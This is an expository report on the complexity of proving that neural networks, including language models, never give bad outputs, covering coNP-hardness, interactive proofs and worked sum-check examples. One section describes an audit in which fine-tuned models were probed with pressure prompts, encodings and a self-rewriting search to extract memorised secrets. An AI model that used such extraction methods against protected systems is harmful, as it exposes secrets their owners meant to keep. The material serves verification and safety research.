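# Proving that a neural network never gives a bad output: computational complexity and the cost to an honest prover

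## What is claimed, who proves it and who checks it

A neural network is a function computed in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and adds the results, with a simple nonlinear step between layers. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so anyone who has them can compute the output for any input. Engineers usually judge a network by running it on a sample of inputs and counting the errors. The field of neural-network verification instead seeks a proof that covers every input in some range.

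Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory and communication problems need, explains why it is hard to prove that a neural network never gives a bad output. It also offers interactive proofs as a way around part of the difficulty. In an interactive proof, a weak computer checks a result it could not have worked out alone by sending questions to a powerful computer, whose answers may be false. Someone still has to run the powerful computer, and it is much less clear whether that would be practical for a large model.

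### The claim

Take a network N whose inputs are strings of n bits. Add a bad-output test J, a procedure that reads an output and returns 1 if the output counts as bad and 0 if it does not. Running N and then J is one computation, so an engineer can lay it out as a single circuit C of logic gates, with n input wires and one output wire. The size of the circuit, |C|, is its number of gates. If only some strings are allowed as inputs, C checks for that too and returns 0 on the rest. The universal claim is then

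for all x in {0,1}^n, C(x) = 0.

A counterexample is an allowed input with C(x) = 1, and one is enough to refute the claim.

Verification papers state the problem in much the same form. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pairs a condition on inputs with an "unsafe" condition on outputs, which corresponds to J. Most of this literature uses real-valued inputs, although strings of bits are closer to what a physical machine handles.

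The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) include a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, and its weights are decimals such as 0.33 and −1.03, like those that training produces. The notes give its output for three inputs, which is 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). It seems to return roughly the larger of the two inputs. This report extends the example by restricting both inputs to whole numbers from 0 to 15, so that n = 8, and calling an output bad if it exceeds 16. Only one of the 256 inputs then gives a bad output, (15, 0), for which the network returns 16.24. Anyone who knows that input can refute the claim that the network never gives a bad output with one run of C, while a tester who picks inputs at random has a 1 in 256 chance of finding it on each try.

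If the threshold is raised to 17, the universal claim becomes true, but no single run proves it. Running the network on all 256 inputs would prove it, but four runs are enough. The three weights into the output are positive, so the output is a convex function of the inputs, and a convex function on a square is largest at one of the corners. This argument would fail if a weight in the last layer were negative. The fallback is to check every input, which takes about 2^n × |C| steps. For a message of 40 characters at eight bits each, n = 320, and 2^320 is about 2 × 10^96.

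*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a verification tool as one that either certifies the property for the whole input region or returns a counterexample. A counterexample is a short string that anyone can check. But there is no obvious short certificate that no counterexample exists. A certificate here is a written proof that a reader can check without asking questions.

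The universal claim is only as good as J's test for bad outputs. Bollig points out that nobody can define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need a network. Other properties can be stated exactly, such as that small changes to an image do not change its classification, or that a loan decision does not depend on the applicant's gender. The definition above covers exactly the properties that a circuit can test.

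### Where the claim sits among complexity classes

In complexity theory, a problem is an infinite family of questions, such as "given a circuit C, is C(x) = 0 for all x?" Theorists classify problems by how the computation needed to answer grows with the length of the question. A particular network with a particular test is a single instance of a problem. A program that just prints the correct yes or no would solve it, so no complexity class applies to it on its own.

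An algorithm runs in polynomial time if some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube, bounds the number of steps. Theorists treat this as the rough meaning of "efficient". The classes that matter here are these:

| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time | Given C and one input x, is C(x) = 1? |
| NP | Problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, checkable in polynomial time | Does C have a counterexample? |
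| coNP | Problems in which every "no" has such a certificate | Is C free of counterexamples? |
| #P | The counting versions of NP problems | How many counterexamples does C have? |
| PSPACE | Problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win in a board game that ends after n moves? |
| BPP | Problems solvable in polynomial time with coin tosses and a small chance of error | Are two polynomials, each written as a product of sums, the same? (Compare their values at random points.) |

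The universal claim is in coNP. It is also in PSPACE, because a computer can run C on every input in turn, reusing the same memory and keeping only a counter between runs. This exhaustive check takes exponential time but little more memory than a single run.

A reduction is a fast translation of one problem's questions into another's that preserves the answers. For example, satisfiability is the problem of whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. A formula is already a small circuit, so using it as C reduces satisfiability to the problem of whether a counterexample exists. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it, so a fast algorithm for one complete problem would give fast algorithms for the whole class. For networks built from the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers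 with zero, Bollig proves that the universal claim is coNP-complete. Some papers, including *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), call neural network verification NP-complete, a label that fits the question of whether a counterexample exists rather than the universal claim that none does.

All of this assumes a limit on how long the network runs. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied a ReLU network only four neurons wide that takes its own output as its next input, and asked whether some starting point leads into a given region. If the step limit is written with one symbol per step, the problem is NP-complete. If it is written in binary, the limit can be exponentially larger than its number of digits, and the problem is complete for NEXP, the version of NP with exponential instead of polynomial time. With no limit, the problem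 is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. A language model also runs repeatedly, once for each token (word or piece of a word) it writes, so the universal claim about it stays in coNP only if C contains a copy of the network for every token up to some maximum length. If the model picks its tokens at random, the random bits can be included in the n input bits.

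Every statement about hardness here depends on unproven conjectures, such as the conjecture that P is smaller than NP. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists the separation of such classes among the important open problems, and nobody has even proved that P differs from PSPACE. If every true universal claim had a short certificate, NP and coNP would be equal. Most theorists doubt that they are, but nobody has ruled it out.

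### Proof by questioning

A reader checks a certificate alone. The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* introduces the alternative, a proof in which the prover and the checker interact, with a taste test. Marla tells Arthur that she can distinguish Coke from Pepsi. She turns her back, he tosses a coin to decide which drink goes in which cup, and she tastes both and names them. They do this 50 times. If Marla cannot tell the drinks apart, her chance of naming them correctly every time is 2^−50, or about one in 10^15. If she succeeds, Arthur is convinced, although he has learnt nothing about how she does it.

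In the general definition a prover and a verifier exchange messages about a claim that both can read. The verifier tosses coins and runs in time polynomial in the length of the claim. Two conditions have to hold:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, a prover that follows the protocol, the honest prover, makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover whatsoever makes the verifier accept with probability above 1/3.

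The two fractions are conventional, because repeating the protocol and taking the majority verdict reduces the chance of error exponentially. Soundness makes no assumption about the prover's honesty, its computing power or how it finds its answers, so the definition suits an untrusted prover.

The chance of error comes from the verifier's random coin flips and is not a fraction of inputs. A verifier who accepts the universal claim has evidence about all 2^n inputs, with a small risk of having accepted a false claim. Testing the network on a million inputs gives certainty about those inputs but proves nothing about the rest.

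The verifier's coin tosses are essential. If the prover could predict the verifier's questions, it could write out the entire conversation in advance, and the transcript would serve as an ordinary certificate, so interactive proofs would cover only problems in NP. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, and then Shamir, showed around 1990 that with coins, the problems that have interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE. This theorem, known as IP = PSPACE, surprised researchers, who had expected interactive proofs to extend NP only slightly.

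*Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) restates the theorem in terms of a computation. If the computation takes time T and memory S on an input of length n, a verifier can check its result in time polynomial in S and n, regardless of T. The exhaustive check takes time about 2^n times |C| but only about as much memory as a single run, so the verifier's work is polynomial in |C|. The universal claim therefore has an interactive proof, and the standard way to build one is the sum-check protocol, which works with polynomials in place of circuits.

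### Four costs

That conclusion concerns the verifier. Any proof involves at least four tasks, and the resources they require can differ enormously. Someone has to find the proof, which means discovering that the claim holds and why. Someone has to write it down or, in an interactive proof, compute the answers to the verifier's questions. The prover has to send the messages to the verifier, and the verifier has to check them.

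A counterexample may take something like 2^n runs of C to find, but it is only n bits long and can be checked with one run. Proving the true claim about Bollig's small network meant noticing that three weights were positive, which anyone who had designed the network that way would already have known. When a program that decides satisfiability reports that no assignment works, it can back the verdict with a written proof. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) notes that these proofs may run to petabytes for complex problems. Even after the search is over, whoever checks the verdict still has to receive and read the file.

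Classical theory measured the verifier's time and the length of the conversation, but not the prover's work. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, who introduced interactive proofs in 1985, wrote in the passage that opens *Interactive proofs* that it "does not matter how long must the prover compute". They were asking what a verifier with limited computing power can be convinced of, so they only needed a convincing prover to exist. The definition of NP likewise requires a certificate to exist, however hard it is to find. Couillard and colleagues observe that an honest prover that naively enumerates every possibility is enough for proving theorems about complexity classes. They think this is also why hardly anyone has used interactive proofs to certify the output of real reasoning software. Later work included the prover's running time in the definition, measured against the time T of the computation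 being checked.

People concerned with AI safety have reason to want claims about all inputs, because a widely used model will meet inputs its testers never tried, some of them from people looking for one that makes it misbehave. A good average score is little evidence of how the model will handle that input. Many of the tasks are also too much work for a human to check directly. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) therefore treats the AI model as the powerful, untrusted prover and the human as the weak verifier. Its protocols check one computation on one input at a time, whereas a proof of the universal claim would cover every input in advance. In either case the prover is a real machine with limited computing resources, so the amount of work it must do matters. The theorem IP = PSPACE guarantees that a weak verifier can check the universal claim, but it does not guarantee a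 similar limit on the prover's work.

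## How hard it is to decide that no input gives a bad output

Deciding whether a ReLU network never gives a bad output is coNP-complete. Proving this requires a way to turn any logical formula into a network that avoids bad outputs exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a compact construction that uses a ReLU network to count clauses.

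### A network that counts satisfied clauses

Satisfiability is NP-complete even when the formula is a list of clauses that must all hold and each clause is an "or" of three literals. A literal is a variable or its negation. This version of the problem is called 3-SAT. Wurm's network has one input per variable, 1 for true and 0 for false, and outputs the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies.

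A formula with two variables and two literals per clause is enough to show how the network works:

(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y)

Each of the four possible assignments makes exactly one clause false, so no assignment satisfies the formula.

The first hidden layer has two ReLU nodes for each literal. For the variable x, the next layer combines them into

a(x) = 2 ReLU(x − 1/2) − 2 ReLU(x − 1)

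a(not x) = 2 ReLU(1/2 − x) − 2 ReLU(−x)

At x = 1, a(x) is 1 and a(not x) is 0, and at x = 0 the values are swapped. The second hidden layer has two nodes for each clause, which compute ReLU(s) and ReLU(s − 1), where s is the sum of the clause's literals. The output node adds up ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) over all the clauses. This difference caps each clause's sum at 1, so a clause with two true literals still counts once. The network has eight nodes for the four literals, eight for the four clauses and one for the output, or 17 besides the two inputs. For n variables and m clauses, it has 4n + 2m + 1 nodes besides the inputs.

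| Input (x, y) | x or y | x or not y | not x or y | not x or not y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| (0.75, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now let the bad-output test return 1 if the output is 4 or more. The universal claim is that the output never reaches 4, which is true because the formula is unsatisfiable. Without the last clause, the input (1, 1) would satisfy the formula. The network for that shorter formula would output its maximum of 3 on (1, 1), so this input would be a counterexample to the claim that the output never reaches 3.

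The last two rows of the table show that fractional inputs do not raise the maximum output. Wurm proves that, for every formula, rounding each coordinate of a real-valued input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The largest possible output is therefore m if the formula is satisfiable and at most m − 1 if it is not. Anyone who could estimate this maximum to within less than a half could decide satisfiability, so allowing a small error in the output does not make the problem easier.

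The example is easy because each of its clauses has only two literals, and fast algorithms decide satisfiability for such formulas. With three literals per clause, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. The same construction turns a 3-SAT formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses into a network of 12,001 nodes, which is tiny by current standards, and the translation takes time proportional to the length of the formula. If a fast procedure could decide for every network, including those built from formulas, that no input gives a bad output or that some input does, it could therefore also be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

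### Guessing which nodes are active

When inputs are strings of bits, the problem is in coNP because a counterexample serves as the certificate. But a real-valued counterexample might have more digits than a polynomial-time checker can read. Katz and colleagues missed this in 2017, when they first claimed that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired the proof with a different certificate in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

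A ReLU node is active when the sum that enters it is positive, and inactive otherwise. Sälzer and Lange's certificate lists the active nodes, using one bit per node. A checker can replace each active node by its incoming sum and each inactive node by zero. This turns the network into a linear function that gives the same output as the network on every input that matches the list. Linear inequalities describe which inputs match the list, which inputs are allowed and which outputs are bad. The checker can then use linear programming to decide in polynomial time whether any single input satisfies all of them.

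In the example, the same nodes are active for all inputs with x and y between 1/2 and 1 and x + y at least 3/2, and the output in this region is 2x + 2y − 1. Solving the linear program shows that the output cannot reach 4 here, because its largest value is 3, at (1, 1).

That settles one activation pattern. Proving that no input gives a bad output this way means dealing with every pattern, and 17 ReLU nodes have 2^17 = 131,072 of them, although most match no input. Sälzer and Lange observe that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU nodes stays below a fixed bound. This helps little with large networks, because each further node can double the number of patterns. The difficulty comes from the ReLU nodes, since without them the whole question would be a single linear program.

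Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the hardness half of the older proof. Katz and colleagues had used a small subnetwork that was meant to force each input to be 0 or 1, but it also allowed fractions. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with one that computes |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Wurm's network doesn't need such a subnetwork, because fractional inputs never give a better result than whole-number ones.

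### Very simple networks are enough

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their network adds up |x_i − 1/2| over the n inputs and subtracts a penalty for each clause that the inputs fail to satisfy. With inputs between 0 and 1, the output can reach n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds. They also prove hardness when every weight and bias is zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number, whatever those two numbers are. In another of their constructions, each ReLU node has only one input.

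*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) extended the result for one hidden layer to almost any range of inputs. The proof starts from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights. The problem is to decide whether some division of the nodes into two groups gives the edges between the groups a positive total weight. The corresponding network has one input x_i for each node i of the graph. Each edge adds its weight times |x_i − x_j| to the output, which takes two ReLU nodes. If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the output is the total weight of the edges between the groups. The paper proves that if any input gives a positive output, then some division of the graph's nodes has a positive total weight between its groups.

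Halving all the inputs to this network halves its output, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is positive at points as close to the origin as one likes. Changing the biases moves those points to the middle of any other region. Deciding whether the output stays below a threshold is therefore coNP-hard for every threshold and every input range with some interior, however small. Froese and colleagues describe the case of one hidden layer and one output as open until their paper, though Sälzer and Lange had already proved hardness in that case for inputs in a box. The new result from Froese and colleagues is that shrinking the range of allowed inputs does not remove the worst-case hardness.

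Reducing the number of inputs makes the problem easier. Froese and colleagues show that for a network with d inputs and a single layer of m hidden nodes, it is enough to test at most 2m^(d−1) or 2^(m+1) directions, whichever is smaller. For a fixed d, the first number is polynomial in m. But with a small image of 784 pixels as input and 100 hidden nodes, the smaller number is 2^101, about 2.5 × 10^30.

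Many other properties that a buyer or regulator might want are equally hard to decide. Wurm proves coNP-completeness for non-interference (the output does not depend on a private part of the input), monotonicity (raising an input never lowers the output) and counterfactual fairness, as in the earlier example of loan decisions. The complexity is higher still for deciding whether one hidden trigger works on every input, as with a planted backdoor, or when the weights may vary as well as the inputs.

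### Rounded arithmetic does not help

Deployed networks use finite-precision arithmetic rather than exact real numbers. Engineers often quantise them, storing the weights and doing the arithmetic in a small fixed number of bits. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, prove that deciding whether a counterexample exists is still NP-complete, even though each input then has only finitely many possible values. They prove hardness with the same translation from 3-SAT, whose weights are 0, 1/2 and 1, which any reasonable number format can represent exactly. The sums inside the network are no larger than the number of clauses, so they fit in a logarithmic number of bits.

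Many readers took a result by Henzinger and colleagues (2021) to show that quantisation makes verification much harder, raising its complexity from NP to PSPACE. Alsmann and colleagues call this a widespread misunderstanding. The 2021 result was only a lower bound, and it used bit-vector formulas to describe allowed inputs and bad outputs, whereas most verification work uses linear inequalities. Bit-vector formulas can refer to individual bits and describe much more irregular sets.

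The classification by Alsmann and colleagues shows that a second condition matters too. The rise to PSPACE happens only if the question gives the network with exact weights and separately names the number of bits to use, written as an ordinary number. A number with k digits can name a width of about 10^k bits, so a short question can describe an enormous computation. Stated for the universal claim, the results are:

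| How the question gives the network | Linear inequalities | Bit-vector formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already rounded | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Exact weights, with the bit width as a separate number | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The bottom right entry holds for fixed-point numbers, and for floating-point numbers if the size of the exponent is fixed. For general floating-point numbers, the exact class is still open. This doesn't affect the circuit C, which has a separate wire for every bit, so a large bit width makes the circuit itself large. For a quantised network with an efficient bad-output test, the universal claim stays in coNP.

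C must still include the rounding. Most verification tools assume exact real arithmetic, but Alsmann and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard showing that a guarantee for the idealised network can fail for the program that actually runs.

### Language models that must not leak

For a language model, the input is a prompt, and the bad outputs could be any that a program can recognise. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, studied models that must not disclose a secret. Their test for a bad output is a "leakage judge", a program that checks whether the response contains the secret. The judge can first try to undo translations or encodings.

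They first consider deterministic decoding, in which the model always gives the same response to the same prompt. Certifying that no prompt up to a given length causes a leak is then coNP-complete. The proof uses a model that outputs the secret exactly when the prompt encodes a satisfying assignment. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved a matching result for prompt engineering. It is NP-complete to decide whether some prompt of limited length makes a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, give a particular answer.

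These proofs build a new model for each formula. Feng and Stiller also construct a single transformer whose weights never change. A fixed opening part of the prompt contains the formula, the user can complete the prompt freely, and the model checks whether the completion satisfies the formula before it answers. Certifying that no completion leaks is coNP-complete, although only the opening text and the lengths of the completion and response vary between instances. The problem is therefore hard even for one fixed network, but that network has to evaluate formulas step by step, and Feng and Stiller built theirs for that purpose.

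Finding a repair is harder still. Suppose an engineer may modify the system within stated limits and wants to know whether some modification stops every leak while preserving a list of harmless responses. Feng and Stiller show that this problem is complete for a class one level above NP and coNP, because it asks whether a modification exists that works for all prompts. Repair is easy, however, if the engineer may add a trusted filter that runs the judge on each response and replaces anything flagged with a fixed safe reply. The combined system then satisfies the universal claim by construction, though its safety in practice depends on the quality of the judge.

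### A limit on the probability of a leak

Most deployed models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can leak on one run and not on another. The universal claim defined so far counts the random bits among the inputs, so it means that no prompt leaks under any random choice. Feng and Stiller show that deciding this zero-probability version is still coNP-complete. An operator might accept a weaker guarantee, such as that no prompt leaks with probability above 1%.

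The weaker guarantee, that no prompt's leak probability exceeds the limit, is harder to decide. One leaking response does not show that a prompt breaks it, because that depends on what fraction of the random choices lead to a leak. If a response uses 100 random bits, there are 2^100 possible choices. Even for a single prompt, comparing the probability exactly with a fixed cutoff is complete for PP, the class of problems of deciding whether more than half of all random choices lead to "yes". Certifying the limit for all prompts is complete for coNP^PP, which contains the problems of deciding whether a claim holds in every case when checking each case is a PP problem. This holds for every fixed rational cutoff strictly between 0 and 1.

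An exhaustive check still needs little memory, so the problem remains in PSPACE and has an interactive proof. There are also two ways to avoid the extra difficulty, one of which matters more in practice than the other.

One way to make certification easier is to restrict where the randomness enters. If the model computes a complete table of possible responses and their probabilities, then makes a single random draw from it, anyone can add up the probabilities of the leaking responses. Certification then drops back to coNP. Ordinary language models instead draw one token at a time, and compute each token from the text so far, including the tokens already drawn. Feng and Stiller construct a fixed transformer that samples this way, using a common rule called top-p sampling. For this transformer, certification at a cutoff of one half is coNP^PP-complete.

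The other option is to give up exactness. Suppose an operator knows in advance that no prompt has a leak probability between 1% and 2%. Running a suspect prompt several thousand times then shows, with high confidence, which side of the gap it is on. In general, if the gap is not too small, the complexity of certification drops to a version of coNP in which the checker of a counterexample may use randomness. Few operators would care whether a risk is exactly 1% or very slightly higher, so they probably need only the approximate version. But choosing a cutoff does not guarantee a gap, so someone has to justify assuming one. Even with a gap, certification still involves a search over all prompts.

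### When attention makes the problem tractable

These results assume only that the model is efficient, but real architectures have more structure. A transformer passes information between positions in a text through attention heads, each of which takes a weighted average of values computed at the positions it covers. Global heads cover the whole prompt, while local heads cover only a short window of neighbouring tokens.

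Feng and Stiller found a class of transformers for which certification takes polynomial time. The model has one global head in its last layer and chooses between two outputs by the sign of a number f. If token i contributes the value v_i with positive weight b_i, then

f = β + (Σ b_i v_i) / (Σ b_i)

for some constant β. Suppose that the output is bad when f is positive. Multiplying by the denominator, which is positive, does not change the sign, so the output is bad exactly when

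Σ b_i (β + v_i) > 0.

This is a plain sum with one term per position. In the simplest case, each term depends only on its own token, so an algorithm can pick the worst token at each position separately, without considering combinations. If the sum of the worst terms is not positive, no prompt gives a bad output.

The method still works if layers with short local windows come before the global head. Each term then depends on up to R neighbouring tokens. The algorithm moves through the prompt from left to right and stores, for each possible choice of the last R − 1 tokens, the largest sum reachable so far. Its running time grows like the vocabulary size raised to a multiple of R, which is polynomial if the vocabulary is fixed and R grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt length. The algorithm may still be impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with R = 5 already gives about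 3 × 10^23 possible windows.

With two heads, f contains two fractions with different denominators. Clearing the denominators multiplies together terms from different positions, so the best token at one position depends on the choices at all the others. Two heads in a single global layer are enough to make exact certification coNP-complete, although that proof relies on differences in f that can be exponentially small. The problem is still hard with larger differences in a model that has two global layers with one head each. Feng and Stiller use such a model to encode the problem of dividing a graph's nodes to cut as many edges as possible. The first layer computes two summaries for each possible edge, and the second combines them into one total. Rounding error does not cause the hardness here, since the numbers need only a logarithmic number of bits and f is never close to zero.

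The difficulty therefore depends on whether a model mixes information locally or mixes it globally more than once, not just on its depth. Large language models generally have many layers with long-range attention, so the polynomial-time algorithm does not apply to them. The algorithm also assumes exact fractions and no further processing after the last head. A particular trained model may still have some other structure that a prover could use.

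All of these results assume a limit on prompt length. Without one, the complexity depends heavily on how the transformer is idealised. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies heads that attend to a single position, and shows that deciding whether such a model accepts any text is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. The shortest text the model accepts can be doubly exponentially long in the size of the model. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves the question undecidable for a richer idealisation, in which heads average over several positions and position information has unlimited size. With fixed-width arithmetic, the question is decidable but still NEXPTIME-hard. Real systems have a maximum prompt length, so deciding whether every prompt gives an acceptable output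 stays in coNP.

### What an audit of a few hundred prompts misses

Because a full check takes so much computation, auditors usually try a limited number of prompts instead. Feng and Stiller measured how much this misses by exhaustively checking a domain small enough to allow it. They further trained two open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to memorize made-up 16-character secrets, each attached to the name of a fictitious project. They also trained the models to refuse requests for the secrets, at three levels of strictness. This produced six models with eight secrets each, or 48 secret-model pairs to test.

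Each secret had 4,096 prompts, one for every combination of eight ways of framing a role, eight wordings of the request, eight output formats and eight kinds of pressure. Twelve free input bits therefore specify the prompt, since 2^12 = 4,096. The models always chose the most likely next token, and a program searched each response for the complete secret, including copies in base64, a common text encoding. Running every prompt showed that 30 of the 48 pairs leaked on at least one prompt and 18 never leaked. Sixteen comparison pairs, in which the model had never seen the secret, produced no leaks.

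An auditor who picked 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would, on average, find no leak in about 12 of the 30 leaking pairs (41.06%). Most of these misses come from 13 pairs with at most seven leaking prompts each. If only one prompt leaks, a sample of 256 has a 1 in 16 chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires running 3,892 prompts. The 41% figure depends on how rare the leaks were in these pairs, and the same sample would be far less likely to catch a model with one leaking prompt among billions.

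Choosing prompts more carefully did not solve the problem. Feng and Stiller tried a rule that favours features of prompts that have already leaked. In a typical run it found about 28% of the leaking prompts, against an expected 6% for random selection, but it still found no leak in 43% of the leaking pairs. The rule cannot guide the search until a first leak has been found. In another experiment they used a search program that rewrites its own prompts and scores them by how much of the secret appears in the response. Over 423 pairs in a larger set of models, the average share of secrets that it failed to recover fell from 82% after 16 attempts to 51% after 256. The complete check covered 15 of the pairs for which the search had found nothing, and 10 of them leaked.

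The complete check covers only its 4,096 prompts. The search program recovered one secret from a pair that had passed them all, using prompts from outside that set. When Feng and Stiller processed the same prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, 31 pairs leaked instead of 30. The results differed for 342 of the 2,658 prompts that leaked in at least one of the two runs. Repeating the one-at-a-time run in the same order reproduced every response exactly, so the difference was not random. A likely cause is that floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions. A proof about the circuit C therefore covers a deployed model only if C reproduces the hardware's arithmetic in the same order.

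Feng and Stiller also prove that an auditor who learns only whether each prompt leaked must run all 4,096 before declaring a pair safe, because any prompt left out could be the one that leaks. Their proof does not depend on any conjecture about complexity classes, but it does not cover a prover who can read the weights. Such a prover may do much better. In Bollig's small network, for example, three positive weights made 252 of the 256 runs unnecessary.

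## An interactive proof that no counterexample exists, step by step

The sum-check protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan lets a verifier check the universal claim with much less computation than running C on every input, provided that a powerful prover answers its questions. The verifier exchanges n rounds of messages with the prover and then evaluates one polynomial at one random point. The result depends on all 2^n inputs, although the verifier never runs C on any of them.

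### From a circuit to a polynomial

Arithmetisation replaces each logic gate with arithmetic that gives the same result on 0 and 1:

- NOT p becomes 1 − p
- p AND q becomes p × q
- p OR q becomes 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

The OR rule follows from the other two, since "p or q" means that p and q are not both false. Unlike the circuit, the polynomial is also defined at numbers other than 0 and 1. At x = 3 and y = 2, for example, "x or y" equals 1 − (−2)(−1) = −1. This value has no logical meaning, but the protocol depends on such values.

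The clause-counting network from the four-clause example gives a bad output exactly when all four clauses hold. On 0/1 inputs, its circuit C therefore computes the same function as the formula, and it is simpler to work with the formula. Its clauses become:

| Clause | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| x or y | x + y − xy |
| x or not y | 1 − y + xy |
| not x or y | 1 − x + xy |
| not x or not y | 1 − xy |

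Let g(x, y) be the product of the four. In general, let g be the polynomial for C. It equals 1 at every counterexample and 0 at every other 0/1 input, so adding up its values over all 0/1 inputs counts the counterexamples. The universal claim becomes

Σ g(x_1, …, x_n) = 0, summed over all 0/1 inputs.

The prover and verifier do all their arithmetic modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. The remainders form a finite field F with p elements, so numbers stay short however many multiplications g contains. The modulus has to be prime because the protocol relies on the fact that a non-zero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots. This fails modulo 8, where X² − 1 has degree 2 but is zero at 1, 3, 5 and 7.

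The prime also has to be larger than 2^n. A circuit with eight input bits can have up to 256 counterexamples, so if the arithmetic were modulo 101, a circuit with exactly 101 or 202 counterexamples would have a sum of 0 and would seem to have none. In *Interactive proofs*, the prover proposes a prime between 2^n and 2^(2n), and the verifier tests that it is prime. Each field element then takes at most 2n bits. The four-clause formula has two variables, so its count is at most 4 and a field of 101 elements is large enough. In this field, −12 equals 89.

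### A run with an honest prover

The prover claims that g(0,0) + g(0,1) + g(1,0) + g(1,1) = 0. The verifier asks for the polynomial that remains after summing over y and leaving x open. The honest prover works it out and sends

g1(X) = g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 2X(1 − X).

The verifier cannot tell directly whether this is the right polynomial. It can check that the degree is at most 4, which must hold because x occurs once in each of four clauses. It can also check that g1(0) + g1(1) equals the claimed sum of 0, which it does because both values are 0.

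The verifier now draws a random field element, say 3, and computes g1(3) = 2 × 3 × (−2) = −12. This leaves a new claim with one variable fewer:

g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = −12.

The verifier sends the 3 to the prover, who replies with g with x set to 3 and y left open:

g2(Y) = (3 − 2Y)(1 + 2Y)(3Y − 2)(1 − 3Y) = 36Y⁴ − 72Y³ + 17Y² + 19Y − 6.

Here g2(0) and g2(1) are both −6, which add up to −12 as required. The verifier draws a second random element, say 2, and computes g2(2) = 100. The remaining claim, g(3, 2) = 100, contains no sum, so the verifier can check it without the prover. At (3, 2) the four clause polynomials have the values −1, 5, 4 and −5, whose product is 100, so the verifier accepts.

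### A run with a lying prover

Without its last clause, the formula has one satisfying assignment, (1, 1), so there is one counterexample and the true sum is 1. Suppose that a prover still claims a sum of 0. The correct first polynomial is 2X − X², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, so sending it would expose the lie at once. The prover has to send something else, and could reuse 2X − 2X² from the honest run. If the verifier again draws 3 and then 2, the exchange goes like this:

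| | Prover's version | Correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over all inputs | 0 | 1 |
| First polynomial | 2X − 2X² | 2X − X² |
| Its value at 3 | −12 | −3 |
| Second polynomial | −12Y³ + 20Y² − 8Y − 6 | −12Y³ + 20Y² + Y − 6 |
| Its value at 2 | −38 | −20 |

Both false polynomials pass the check at 0 and 1. The second equals −6 at both points, and these values add up to the −12 the prover has to defend. But the verifier then computes g(3, 2) from the three clauses, gets −1 × 5 × 4 = −20 instead of −38, and rejects.

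The lie succeeds only if the verifier randomly draws a point where the false and correct polynomials have the same value. The false and correct first polynomials agree only at 0. If the verifier had drawn 0, the remaining claim would have been true, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. The false and correct second polynomials also agree only at 0, so this particular lie succeeds with probability just under 2/101.

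A cleverer prover could do a little better. With three clauses, the verifier accepts polynomials of degree up to 3. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than three points, because their difference has at most three roots. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) describes this fact as central to all interactive proof protocols. Each of the two draws therefore lands on such a point with probability at most 3/101, so the verifier catches any lying prover at least 94% of the time.

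The same reasoning works for any number of variables. As long as the current claim is false, the prover has to send a false polynomial, and the next claim is false too unless the random draw hits one of at most d points of agreement. After n rounds the verifier checks the last claim alone. The probability of accepting a false claim is therefore at most

n × d / |F|,

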